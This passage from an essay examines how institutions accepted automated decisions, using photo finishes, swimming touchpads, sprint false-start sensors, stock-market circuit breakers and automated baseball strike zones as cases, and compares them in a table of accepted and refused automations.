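Collina's denial is therefore convincing for interference, where officials have evidence that the alert leaves out. For position, the VAR can catch an error in what the system measured but can seldom dispute a margin of a few centimetres. The rate at which officials reject alerts would be a useful test of their independence, but FIFA does not appear to have published it. In *FIFA Chief Refereeing Officer Pierluigi Collina reflects on refereeing*, Collina (2026) reported after the group stage that four goal kicks and 11 throw-ins had exceeded the new five-second limit, but he gave no figures for offside alerts, alerts that assistants ignored, or flags that the VAR later reversed.

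## Races: photo finishes, touchpads and start sensors

Football officials confirm offside measurements that they can seldom dispute. Racing authorities go further by letting a machine's record of the finish override what officials saw, even where a person still has to read the record. An official sees a finish once, from one position, in a fraction of a second. Even an imperfect recording can improve on that, because officials can enlarge it, study it again and show it to a colleague who may notice a mistake.

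### How a photo-finish camera works

A photo-finish camera points along the finish line and repeatedly records only a thin vertical strip. The final picture places these strips side by side in the order they were recorded. Its vertical direction represents height, as in an ordinary photograph, but its horizontal direction represents time. A small horizontal gap between two horses in the picture therefore means that they crossed the line at slightly different times.

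In the resulting image, anything that stays still on the line becomes a horizontal streak, and a runner who slows down there looks stretched. But the order of finish is easy to define, because the winner is whoever appears in the earliest strip. A racehorse at 17 metres per second moves 17 mm in a thousandth of a second, so a camera that records 1,000 strips per second can separate two noses about 2 cm apart.

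American racetracks began using photo-finish cameras in the late 1930s, and the cameras spread through horse racing over the next two decades. Betting was growing, many people thought the sport was corrupt, and the authorities wanted results that the public could trust. The organisers of the 1952 Helsinki Olympics also used photo finishes.

In British horse racing, a judge reads the photo-finish picture and announces the order. Photo-finish judges in athletics do the same, looking for the runner's torso because a head or an outstretched arm does not count. The camera measures the finish, and the judge decides where a nose or a chest begins in the picture without weighing it against a memory of the race.

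### Correct pictures, wrong results

Judges can still misread a photo finish. At Kempton, near London, on a Friday night in 2018, the judge ruled that Bird For Life had beaten the favourite, Oregon Gift, by a nose. The judge looked at the photograph again, and the result was reversed the following Wednesday, according to Racing Post's *Punters out of pocket as Kempton result is amended in photo-finish farce* (2018).

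Oregon Gift's owner could still get the prize money, but the original result stood for betting, and only some bookmakers chose to pay out on the new one. Brant Dunshea of the British Horseracing Authority (BHA) said that judges could misread close photographs at first glance and worked under time pressure. According to Sky Sports' *BHA apologise after photo error*, the BHA promised that a second official would be able to review every photo finish before the "weighed in" signal, after which bookmakers settle bets.

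Two other cases show why that is the right point for a check. Racing Post's *Not again! Kempton result amended after wrong winner called in photo* describes a finish in which an optical illusion made Loving Glance appear to have beaten Albadr. Albadr's distinctive browband showed whose nose was in front, and officials corrected the result before the signal. The Los Angeles Times' *Sportsman’s Park race track in Chicago lost* (1988) reports a race in which the judges corrected second place only when they received an enlarged photograph, about 15 minutes after the track had started paying out. The track lost at least $52,000.

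A second reader cannot help if both readers have the wrong image. Racing Post reported that the photo-finish operator at Sandown, which has two winning posts, gave the judge an image from the wrong one. The judge named the horse ahead at that post as the winner, and officials later had to change the result.

The BHA says its judges are right in the overwhelming majority of close finishes, but it gave no error rate. Officials found each of the known mistakes by looking at a photograph, so these mistakes do not suggest that officials should go back to judging by eye.

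### Devitt and Larson in 1960

Swimming officials had a harder job than racing judges because splashing water can hide a swimmer's hand. At the 1960 Rome Olympics, they had to decide whether John Devitt of Australia or Lance Larson of the United States had won the 100 m freestyle final. According to Olympedia's *100 metres Freestyle, Men*, most observers thought Larson had narrowly won. Devitt congratulated him before leaving the pool.

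Sources differ even on the date of the final, which was more likely 27 August than 26 August. *Swimming and Waterpolo*, the swimming chapter of the official report, prints 26 August at 21.10 above the result, but its timetable puts the final on 27 August at 21.05 and lists men's breaststroke heats for 21.10 on 26 August.

Three judges watched for the winner and another three watched for second place. Three timekeepers timed each swimmer by hand, and a timing machine served as a back-up. Their evidence was as follows:

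| | Devitt | Larson |
|---|---|---|
| First-place judges who chose him | 2 | 1 |
| Second-place judges who chose him | 2 | 1 |
| Hand times, in seconds | 55.2, 55.2, 55.2 | 55.0, 55.1, 55.1 |
| Back-up machine, in seconds | 55.16 | 55.10 |

Three judges had Devitt ahead and three had Larson ahead. The chief judge, Henry Runströmer of Sweden, broke the tie by voting for Devitt, and ruled that Larson's time was 55.2 seconds, the same as Devitt's. According to Olympedia, the chief judge had no vote under the rules, and officials were supposed to break ties with the timing machine.

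Runströmer said he had stood at the finish line and clearly seen Devitt touch first. A photograph in Sports Illustrated showed him about five yards from the line, beside lane 8, while the two swimmers were in lanes 3 and 4. The jury rejected the Americans' appeal, and so did the executive committee of FINA, the sport's governing body, by five votes to three. FINA's president, Jan de Vries, headed both the jury and the committee. Max Ritter, an American on the committee, kept protesting for four years without success.

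The machine in this dispute depended on people too. U.S. Masters Swimming's *Lance Larson, 1980 ISHOF Honor Swimmer* describes an unofficial, manually operated device that recorded touches on paper tapes. World Aquatics (2023), formerly FINA, recalled in its obituary of Devitt that the new machine did not have a reputation for reliability. The dispute was therefore mostly between people who judged the order by eye and people who timed each swimmer by hand, rather than between officials and a machine.

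The times were still good evidence for Larson. All three of his hand times were faster than any of Devitt's three. If the men had touched together and the six timekeepers had made independent errors of the same kind, the chance of Larson getting the three fastest times would have been only 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six times are fastest.

But the errors may not have been independent. Devitt later argued that the timekeepers had missed his touch because his hand was underwater, which could have made all three of his times too slow. He also said in Swimming World's *Throwback Thursday* that he had "always been taught to accept the judge's decision."

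### Touchpads and the rule that ranks them first

A touchpad overcomes Devitt's objection because it can register a touch that nobody sees. After the Rome Olympics, FINA decided that swimming needed electronic timing, and international races have used it since the 1968 Olympics.

Under World Aquatics' current *Swimming Rules*, the starter triggers the clock, and each swimmer stops it by touching a panel on the wall. The panel is 1 cm thick when pressed and extends from 30 cm above the water to 60 cm below it. It must respond to a light hand touch but not to turbulence. A video recording typically provides a back-up time.

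World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2026), in force since February, state that the automatic times and placings are "presumed to be accurate and will take precedence over" those of timekeepers and finish judges. A chief judge in Runströmer's position could no longer overrule the automatic result. Officials can still set the presumption aside if the equipment fails, and a control room supervisor must confirm to the referee that the equipment worked properly during the race.

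If the system misses a swimmer, the others keep the order it recorded, and officials place that swimmer by comparing a back-up time with the automatic ones. When the back-up time comes from a person pressing a button, only that swimmer's result includes a human reaction time. This fallback is imperfect, but the fault is easy to notice, because a swimmer who has finished without a recorded time is much more conspicuous than a tennis ball that landed out without a call.

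In swimming, the touchpad takes precedence at the finish, but people still judge other parts of the race. The referee reviews footage of possible false starts when it is available. World Aquatics (2026) confirmed in August guidance that the referee and the starter do not have to agree and that the referee's decision is final. Other officials watch for illegal strokes and turns.

### The 0.002-second gold medal

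Once electronic timing had replaced hand timing, officials had to decide how much of its precision to use. On 30 August 1972, at the Munich Olympics, Gunnar Larsson of Sweden and Tim McKee of the United States both finished the 400 m individual medley in 4:31.98. The rules at the time required officials to compare thousandths of a second (Lohn, 2023, *When a Tie Was Not a Tie*). Larsson won by 0.002 seconds.

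He averaged 1.47 metres per second (400 metres ÷ 271.98 seconds). At that speed a swimmer covers 2.9 mm in 0.002 seconds, close to the 3 mm that ThinkIB's *Close but not that close* (2012) calculated from rounded figures.

Pool builders cannot guarantee that all lanes are the same length to within 3 mm over a whole race. World Aquatics now allows a 50 m course with touchpads to be up to 10 mm too long, though never too short. A 400 m race has eight lengths, so a lane at the limit would add 80 mm. Swimming that distance at Larsson's speed takes 0.054 seconds, which is 27 times his winning margin.

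This is the worst case under today's rules, and lanes in the same pool may be much closer in length. An error shared by every lane gives nobody an advantage. But Larsson and McKee swam in different lanes, and a difference of less than 0.4 mm per length could account for the result. The clock may have measured their finishing times correctly without showing who swam faster over the same distance.

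Swimming then stopped using thousandths, and swimmers with the same time to the hundredth now share a place. Swimming World lists three shared Olympic titles that followed, in 1984, 2000 and 2016, all in the 50 m or 100 m freestyle.

Timing to hundredths of a second suits those short races, but the same calculation shows that it can be too precise for longer ones. The speeds are about 2.2 metres per second in the 50 m, 1.8 for Larson in the 100 m and 1.47 for Larsson in the medley.

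| Race in a 50 m pool | Most extra distance allowed | Time to swim it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m freestyle | 10 mm | 0.005 seconds |
| 100 m freestyle | 20 mm | 0.011 seconds |
| 400 m medley | 80 mm | 0.054 seconds |

A medley swimmer who wins by 0.01 seconds could therefore, in principle, have won because of the pool. World Aquatics has chosen one simple rule for all distances instead of a different margin for each. That rule is still a more honest use of measurement than a tennis replay that doesn't show the likely error.

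### Devon Allen and the 0.100-second limit

In sprint races, sensors in the starting blocks measure how soon an athlete reacts after the gun. The false-start rule that applied in 2022 treated any reaction under 0.100 seconds as too fast to be genuine. On this reasoning, an athlete who moved sooner must have guessed when the gun would fire, but the guess is inferred from the reaction time rather than measured.

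Devon Allen, an American hurdler about to begin a professional football career, reacted faster than the limit allowed in the 110 m hurdles final at that year's World Championships in Eugene, Oregon. World Athletics' *110 Metres Hurdles men* (2022) lists his reaction time in the 17 July race as 0.099 seconds. Business Insider reported that he had recorded 0.101 in the semi-final, which was legal by a thousandth of a second. Officials disqualified him and refused to let him run under protest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Eagles’ Devon Allen disqualified from 110 meter hurdles* (2022). Grant Holloway won in 13.03 seconds.

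Devon Allen was disqualified from the world championships because, according to Deseret News, he reacted to the gun faster than the rule assumed a person could. He had not moved before it fired. In On3's *Former Oregon star Devon Allen disqualified from World Athletic Championships*, Allen said, "By the rule, a false start," but added that "there's a lot of margin of error there".

That supposition is about human physiology, and the evidence for a limit of exactly 0.100 seconds is weak. Track & Field News' *Devon Allen's False Start DQ Raises A Furor* notes that a 2009 study for the IAAF, as World Athletics was then called, suggested a limit of 0.080 or 0.085 seconds. Either would have allowed Allen's start. Steve Magness, who writes about athletic performance, called the existing limit "an arbitrary standard" in RunBlogRun (2022). The Paralympic sprinter Stef Reid added that pressure on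 the block might come from an athlete adjusting position, without any useful forward movement.

Any limit will produce near misses, and lowering it would let some lucky guesses through. A sport can reasonably choose a limit, publish it and apply it to everyone. This justifies disqualifying Allen under the rule as it stood, but it doesn't show that he guessed.

The readings from Eugene raise a separate doubt about the equipment. RunBlogRun quotes counts of reactions under 0.115 seconds in the men's 100 m and 110 m hurdles at successive World Championships, all with the same supplier of false-start detection:

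| Championships | Reactions under 0.115 seconds |
|---|---|
| 2011, 2013 and 2015 | 0 at each |
| 2017 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2022 | 25 |

Athletes are unlikely to have become so much quicker in three years. Johnson (2022), in *Devon Allen DQ Update*, also argued that the reaction times in Eugene were drastically different. The sensors may have become more sensitive or registered movements earlier. We cannot tell from the counts which year's readings were most accurate, since the older sensors could have been too slow.

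A shift of this kind would be nearly harmless if officials only compared athletes with one another. Suppose every sensor in Eugene recorded reactions 0.010 seconds too early. Allen's true reaction time would then have been 0.109 seconds, and everyone else's would also have been 0.010 seconds slower than recorded, so their order would not change. With a fixed limit, however, the same error can disqualify an athlete who started legally. Consistent equipment is enough to rank athletes fairly, but enforcing a limit also requires accurate readings. In Allen's case, they had to be accurate to a thousandth of a second, the time sound takes to travel about 34 cm.

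Officials could have let Allen run under protest, examined the sensor data afterwards, and removed him from the results if they confirmed the false start. An athlete who really did guess the start can distract the others or win a race that officials later take away. But a reading within a few thousandths of a second of a disputed limit is a good reason to accept those risks, because a later review could not let Allen run the race he had missed.

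## Stock exchanges: automatic trading halts

A stock exchange's circuit breaker resembles the false-start limit in sprinting. In both cases, a machine compares a measurement with a fixed number. The number is a proxy for something nobody has measured, which is whether the athlete guessed when the gun would fire or whether the market has become too disorderly to produce sensible prices. Trading stops once the index has fallen far enough, without anyone deciding whether that particular fall deserves a halt.

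The case for automatic halts is that officials don't have to decide whether to stop trading during a panic, when they have a few minutes, poor information and telephone calls from firms with money at stake. Discussing a halt can itself cause alarm, because traders who hear about it may sell at once to avoid being stuck with their shares. A rule announced in advance removes the need for that discussion. Traders know before the day starts at what level trading will stop and for how long, so they can plan their orders and borrowing.

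### The 1987 crash and the first rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. David Ruder, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, said publicly that day that he might want to discuss a very short trading halt with the New York Stock Exchange. Traders heard this while prices were collapsing, and the SEC had to deny that it was discussing a closure. Hong Kong's exchange closed for the rest of the week, and its main index fell by a third on the day it reopened.

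A commission led by the banker Nicholas Brady gave President Reagan its report on the crash the following January. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) observed that even without planned halts, the disorder had stopped trading wherever buyers ran out or systems failed. It preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The NASD, which regulated American securities dealers, told the Senate in March that it disagreed. But a government working group backed the idea, and in June Gould (1988) testified that its main aim was to reduce dangers to the whole financial system. The SEC approved the first circuit breakers on 19 October 1988, a year to the day after the crash. A 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading for one hour, and a 400-point fall for two. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part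 1*, the industry wanted to give investors more information and more chance to assess it.

The exchanges have since changed the thresholds three times:

| Approved | First threshold | Later thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (then 12%) | 400 points (then 19%) |
| 1997 | 350 points (then 5.4%) | 550 points (then 8.5%) |
| 1998 | 10% | 20% and 30% |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% and 20% |

The 1997 thresholds lasted little more than a year. Because they were fixed numbers of points, they became stricter as the Dow rose, though no one had decided to tighten them. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall, only 4.54% of the index, triggered the first halt under the rules. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for 30 minutes. After it resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and crossed the second threshold, which closed the market for the day.

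SEC staff later concluded that neither halt had been justified. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts their reasons. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that buyers had run out. The second threshold was also close to the first, and reaching it would end the day's trading, so traders may have rushed to sell once the market reopened.

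The circuit breaker worked exactly as its designers intended, but an official watching the market that day would have had good grounds to let trading continue. The main drawback of a rule without discretion is that it allows no such exceptions.

### The flash crash and price bands for single stocks

The 1998 thresholds were too high to halt trading in the next emergency, the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Most securities fell by less than 10% from their 2:40 price, but 14% of them fell further, and some traded for a single cent.

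The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading because the fall was short of 10%. A slightly larger fall would not have triggered it either, because the rule at the time allowed no first-stage halt after 2:30 p.m. But software at the CME, the Chicago futures exchange, automatically paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds after a rapid 5% drop. No committee could have ordered that pause in time. Prices recovered soon afterwards, though the timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery.

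The flash crash also showed that the prices of individual shares can swing wildly without the index reflecting it. Exchanges therefore added circuit breakers for single stocks, and later replaced them with a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. Each share has a price band based on its average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% in either direction for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, and it is wider for very low-priced shares.

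Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100. Exchanges will not execute a trade below $95 or above $105. If sellers are offering shares at $95 and nobody has bought them all after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the company pauses trading for five minutes. Since these limits follow the price, a share can lose much more than 5% over an afternoon without a pause.

On 24 August 2015 these bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds on US exchanges, a scale that nobody had planned for, though the S&P 500 fell only about 5% at its worst. Most of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other securities. Traders normally value a fund from the prices of its holdings. That morning many of the holdings had not started trading or were paused, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.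 Each pause followed the rule for one security, but together the pauses left traders without the prices they needed to value other securities.

### The present US rule, from a close of 6,000

The market-wide rule now uses the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, and compares it with the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are as follows:

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
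|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

If the index reaches 5,580 at 11:00 a.m., trading stops until 11:15. If it then recovers to 5,700 and falls to 5,580 again, trading continues, because each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. The next halt would come at 5,220. If the index first reaches 5,580 at 3:30 p.m., there is no halt, and trading continues for the last half-hour of the day.

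Measuring declines from the previous day's close also affects when trading halts. An index that rises to 6,180 in the morning and then drops to 5,580 has lost 9.7% from its high, but only the 7% drop from the previous close counts under the rule. An index that loses 6% a day for three days loses 16.9% in total without triggering a halt.

Software carries out the whole procedure for shares, and no person makes the final decision to halt trading. The software calculates the day's thresholds before the market opens and then checks the index every second. If the index crosses a threshold, the software alerts the exchanges, which send halt messages for each security they list. After 15 minutes, the exchanges begin auctions that match waiting buyers and sellers at a single opening price.

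### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016, with thresholds much closer together. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both halts occurred on the first day and again on 7 January, when the whole session, including the 15-minute pause, lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

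After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop Chinese investors from selling until the next day. In the US, the threshold for closing the market is 13 points beyond the threshold for the first 15-minute halt. After the US halts of 1997, SEC staff had criticised the same combination of a narrow gap followed by a closure.

The regulator's reversal also shows that people kept control over the rule. Officials let the halts on 4 and 7 January stand, then changed the rule for the days that followed.

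### March 2020 and the official review

The United States did not have another market-wide halt until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had four in eight trading days.

| Date in 2020 | Fall reached 7% | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

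The market opens at 9:30, so on 16 March trading stopped after one second, before most S&P 500 companies had completed their opening auctions.

At the SEC's request, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, reviewed the halts with advisers from large investment and trading firms. This MWCB Working Group found that all 9,000-plus listed securities had halted promptly, and that every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end. The combined share volume in the opening and reopening auctions was close to that in January's opening auctions, which suggests the halts did not drive buyers away.

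The group also found that quoted prices moved unusually far from second to second before the halts and settled down afterwards. It concluded that the halts had probably calmed the market, as intended, and had done no harm.

The mechanism clearly worked, but the evidence that it calmed the market is weaker. Prices usually move most in the first minutes of the day, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, so some calming would have followed anyway. The report concludes that volatility returned to about its January level, but its detailed analysis shows this mainly for exchange-traded products. Ordinary shares settled at the higher level of the surrounding weeks. The reviewers had designed or used the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those four days without halts.

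After 9 March, some reviewers doubted that halts so early in the day made sense. They considered starting the rule at 9:45 or using a higher threshold for the first minutes of trading, but decided that either change would leave investors less protected when prices are often most volatile. Familiarity with halts also seemed to help. Firms were unsure at first how different exchanges handled orders during a halt, and trading reopened fastest after the fourth one. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022.

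### Halts in 2025 and 2026

No US market-wide halt appears to have occurred since. The S&P 500 lost 4.36% on 5 November 2026, its largest daily fall since April 2025, according to the Japanese news report *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That was well short of the 7% threshold.

The sell-off did trigger a 20-minute trading halt in South Korea at 9:03 the next morning, after the country's main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8%. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that this was the Korea Exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. By comparison, the United States has had market-wide halts on five days since 1988.

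Korea's exchange halts trading when an index falls by 8%, 15% or 20% and the fall lasts for more than a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), which covered a halt on 28 July. Another halt followed the next day, when investors sold semiconductor shares over doubts about AI spending (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). On 15 October the exchange halted the KOSDAQ, its market for smaller companies. The index regained more than 5% the following day, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026).

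Indonesia's stock exchange halted trading in March 2025 after a 5% fall, then raised the threshold for a first halt to 8% before the market reopened on 8 April after a long holiday. The index opened more than 8% down that day, triggering another halt. On 16 October 2026, the Jakarta market opened 8.01% lower and trading stopped for 30 minutes, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *IHSG开盘暴跌8%，印尼证券交易所暂停股票交易* (2026).

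An 8% fall is rarer in some markets and periods than in others, so an emergency halt set at a fixed percentage can become routine. The 1997 thresholds became too strict because share prices had risen. Korea's are now reached often because prices swing more widely. Whether these frequent halts are a fault depends on whether the swings reflect a breakdown in trading or investors changing their minds about what companies are worth.

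### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may help cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today and the index is down 6.5%. The fund may sell immediately instead of spreading its orders over the afternoon, because a halt at 7% would delay its sales. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience is the best-known evidence for it. In 2016 a group advising the SEC cited signs that selling in China had intensified near the 7% threshold, and recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%.

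The magnet effect also has theoretical support. According to MIT Sloan, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by the finance professor Hui Chen and his co-authors, models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. The breaker generally lowered share prices throughout, because investors anticipated a possible halt. Prices also became more volatile near the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The model shows that a magnet effect can occur without irrational panic, but not how strong the effect is in a real market.

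The main evidence against the magnet effect comes from March 2020. The WFE, the trade association for exchanges, found in detailed trading data that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect should produce. The MWCB Working Group pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% halt threshold, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. The group's only member who had also served on the 2016 advisory group no longer saw a need for the higher threshold.

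Two near misses are little evidence. Between the introduction of the single-stock bands and the 2021 review, the index fell by 6% or more on five days and reached 7% on four of them. Either a magnet effect or very bad news would produce that pattern. Most of the halts also left traders little time to sell before the index reached the threshold. Futures had already fallen to their overnight limit before the three morning halts. Only 18 March offers a good test of the effect during a slow decline, because the index fell for about two hours before it reached 7%.

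Korea has a related dispute over its "sidecar", a five-minute suspension of computerised program trading when futures prices move sharply. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 72 sidecars across the two Korean markets by 30 July. On both 28 and 29 July, a market-wide halt followed a sidecar. Critics quoted in the article said that investors may rush to trade before the suspension and that orders build up while it lasts. The economist Shin Se-don replied that an overheated market was bound to fall. Most of the 72 sidecars did not lead to a market-wide halt, though some responded to rising prices and so could not have led to one.

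By late September the KOSPI alone had recorded 49 sidecars, compared with 26 in 2008, the year of the global financial crisis. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) notes that the rules date from 2001 and do not distinguish a disrupted market from a temporary imbalance caused by one large trade. The United States dropped its own sidecars in 1999. Hong Kong uses a milder measure that lets a stock keep trading within a price band for five minutes.

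The magnet effect is probably stronger when the halt is longer, because traders have more reason to sell early if the market will close until the next day than if it will pause for 15 minutes. That would explain why the evidence from China, and from the second threshold in 1997, looks worse than the evidence from the 7% halts in 2020. The 20% threshold is therefore the US threshold most likely to attract sellers, but no market-wide fall has reached it since the present rule began, and the review drew no conclusion about it.

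### Where people remain

People choose the thresholds, and this takes a lot of judgement. American regulators and exchanges made them stricter after one crisis and looser after the next, each time in response to a recent mistake. People also choose what to measure. After August 2015, S&P Dow Jones Indices, which calculates the S&P 500, changed its method to use prices from all exchanges. It had previously relied on each share's listing exchange, whose last price could be out of date when a share opened late. The MWCB Working Group still regarded the index as a "single point of failure" and asked for an independent body to calculate it as well.

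People can cancel trades afterwards. On the evening of the flash crash, exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the collapse, so a seller who had received 39% of the earlier price got the shares back, but one who had received 41% did not. No published rule had set this threshold in advance. In March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts had begun, under existing rules on obvious errors.

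Some halts still needed a person to carry them out. The CME did not receive the automatic halt messages in March 2020, so its staff waited on a conference call for the New York Stock Exchange to announce each breach, then stopped futures trading by hand. The staff had no decision to make, but the process took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts.

People still decide when to close markets altogether, except after a 20% fall, when trading stops automatically. They may have to consider whether staff can reach the building safely and whether banks can settle payments, which an index does not show. The New York Stock Exchange stayed shut for the rest of the week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and closed for two days in 2012 because of Hurricane Sandy. The SEC can suspend trading across the country for up to 90 days unless the president objects.

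### Stopping trades and permitting them

A circuit breaker automates only the decision to stop trading. If the S&P 500 is at 5,581 in the earlier example, trading continues by default, although nothing has established that the market is healthy. During the flash crash, trading continued under the market-wide rule while some shares sold for a cent, and exchanges, regulators and traders still had to notice the problem themselves.

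Halts end in the same way. A timer starts the reopening, but no machine confirms that the panic is over or that prices are right. Buyers and sellers find new prices in the auctions, and people go back to watching the market.

This makes a crude trigger easier to accept. A needless 15-minute halt delays trades, while a missed halt leaves people with the powers they would have had without the rule. A machine that had to approve each trade as safe would be far harder to justify, because its mistakes would let harmful trades through with apparent approval. Tennis has no comparably safe error, since a wrong "out" call and a missed one each give the point to the wrong player. The same difference is relevant to automatic halts for AI systems.

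A trading halt can still harm investors. Those who need cash cannot sell, and those who hold futures may be unable to adjust the share positions that offset them. In June 2024, faulty price bands stopped trading in shares that had no problem. The harm grows with the length of the halt, which is a good reason for the US rule to pause trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7% or 13% and to close it only when the fall reaches 20%.

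## What made institutions accept automated decisions

US regulators adopted circuit breakers although nobody could say whether a particular halt would be correct. Sports bodies usually gave accuracy as their reason for automating, but other explanations are plausible. A notorious mistake or a shock such as the pandemic may have forced the change. Players and officials may have got used to the machine while it only corrected human calls. The sports body may have wanted to save money or sell data. It may have imposed automation because it had the power to, or the athletes may have wanted automation.

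### Nine decisions compared

The table compares these explanations with six decisions to automate, two refusals and one reversal. "Yes" means a condition was present, not that it caused the decision. A question mark means there is little public evidence either way.

| Decision | Accuracy argument | Notorious error | Machine corrected human calls first | Outside shock | Money or data | Governing body decided | Those judged wanted it |
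|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted: US Open and ATP Tour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Accepted: Wimbledon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Denied | Yes | Mostly |
| Accepted: Korean baseball | Yes | No | No | No | ? | Yes | Mixed |
| Accepted: swimming touchpads | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | ? | Yes | ? |
| Accepted: football goal-line technology | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes | ? |
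| Accepted: US circuit breakers | No | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Divided |
| Refused: Roland-Garros | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Mostly |
| Refused: full automation in MLB | Yes | Many small ones | Partly | No | ? | Yes | No |
| Reversed: China's circuit breaker | No | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |

All six acceptances had only one condition in common, a governing body with the power to decide. Both refusals and the reversal had one too, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differ. Every acceptance in sport came with an argument about accuracy, but Major League Baseball (MLB) had the same argument and still refused full automation. Institutions sometimes automate without an accuracy argument, as they did with the circuit breakers.

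A notorious error was neither necessary nor sufficient for an institution to automate its decisions. Wimbledon and the Korean league automated without one, and the US Open kept all its line judges for 16 years after the bad overrule against Serena Williams. In American baseball, television has exposed umpires' mistakes every night for decades. According to Wang and colleagues, ESPN began drawing the strike zone on its broadcasts in 2001. MLB started using cameras to train and evaluate umpires that same year.

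The pandemic gave tennis tournaments a reason to keep people off the court, but Roland-Garros kept its line judges. The pandemic gave baseball no similar reason to automate, because the plate umpire stays on the field even when a machine calls every pitch. China's stock-market circuit breaker also followed a shock, the 2015 share-price crash, but lasted four days.

A long period of machine review may have helped institutions accept automation. The US Open used electronic challenges for 14 years before it removed any line judges. Roland-Garros and MLB, which both refused full automation, had no comparable period. Roland-Garros never had electronic challenges, and MLB introduced them in the major leagues only this year. But a review period isn't essential, since Korean baseball went straight from human umpires to full automation after trials in its minor league.

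Nine cases cannot establish causes, because seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways and nine cases cover at most nine of them. The cases also influenced one another, since Wimbledon changed after the ATP did. Hindsight affects which events look important. People remember Frank Lampard's disallowed goal partly because goal-line technology followed, and they forget bad calls that led to no change.

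Even the outcomes can change over time. AFP's *ATP to replace line judges with automatic technology* (April 2023) listed Wimbledon and the French Open as tournaments that had decided against removing human judgement. Wimbledon reversed its decision eighteen months later.

### Why Korea and the United States chose differently

Comparing the two baseball leagues is more useful because they play the same game and had access to similar technology. Korea's league, the KBO, let its club presidents decide, whereas MLB polled minor-league players and staff and found little support for full automation. The players' wishes may well explain the difference, but their formal power is an unlikely explanation because MLB's owners had enough votes to pass a plan alone.

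The Korean results also show what the American players were protecting. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026) analysed 1.2 million pitches from 2021 to 2026. The share of calls that agreed with the automated zone rose from 91.6% in 2023, the last season with human calls, to 98.6% in 2024.

This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because umpires in 2023 were not trying to call the automated zone, so a call that was normal at the time can count as an error. The evidence on bias is stronger. On pitches near the edge of the zone, umpires had favoured whoever was behind in the count. They called strikes 6.1 percentage points more often when the count favoured the batter, and 6.7 points less often when one more strike would put the batter out. Neither tendency was detectable under ABS.

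Framing also lost its value. Some catchers consistently gained more strikes than others under human umpires, but the differences between catchers looked like chance under ABS. Cho and Lee estimate, however, that framing was worth only a few runs per catcher over a season. If the American figure is similar, players rejected full automation to protect a skill that had little effect on results, although even a few runs may matter to a catcher's career.

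Automation also changed which batters had strikes called against them. The old zone varied little with a batter's height, while the automated one scales with it. When ABS took over, the called-strike rate on high pitches rose for taller batters relative to shorter ones, by about 7.5 percentage points for a height difference of 10 cm. The effect on batters' results was close to zero because few pitches land in the affected area.

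Such differences make it hard for players to agree on a zone. The KBO plans to lower the zone's top edge next year, according to *선수협 박해민 신임 회장, 첫 과제는 ABS* (길, 2026). Park Hae-min, who became president of the players' association on 1 December, called this a very sensitive matter because it affects batters and pitchers differently. He wants players to discuss it early in spring training so that the league can try the new zone in preseason games. He also thanked the league for listening.

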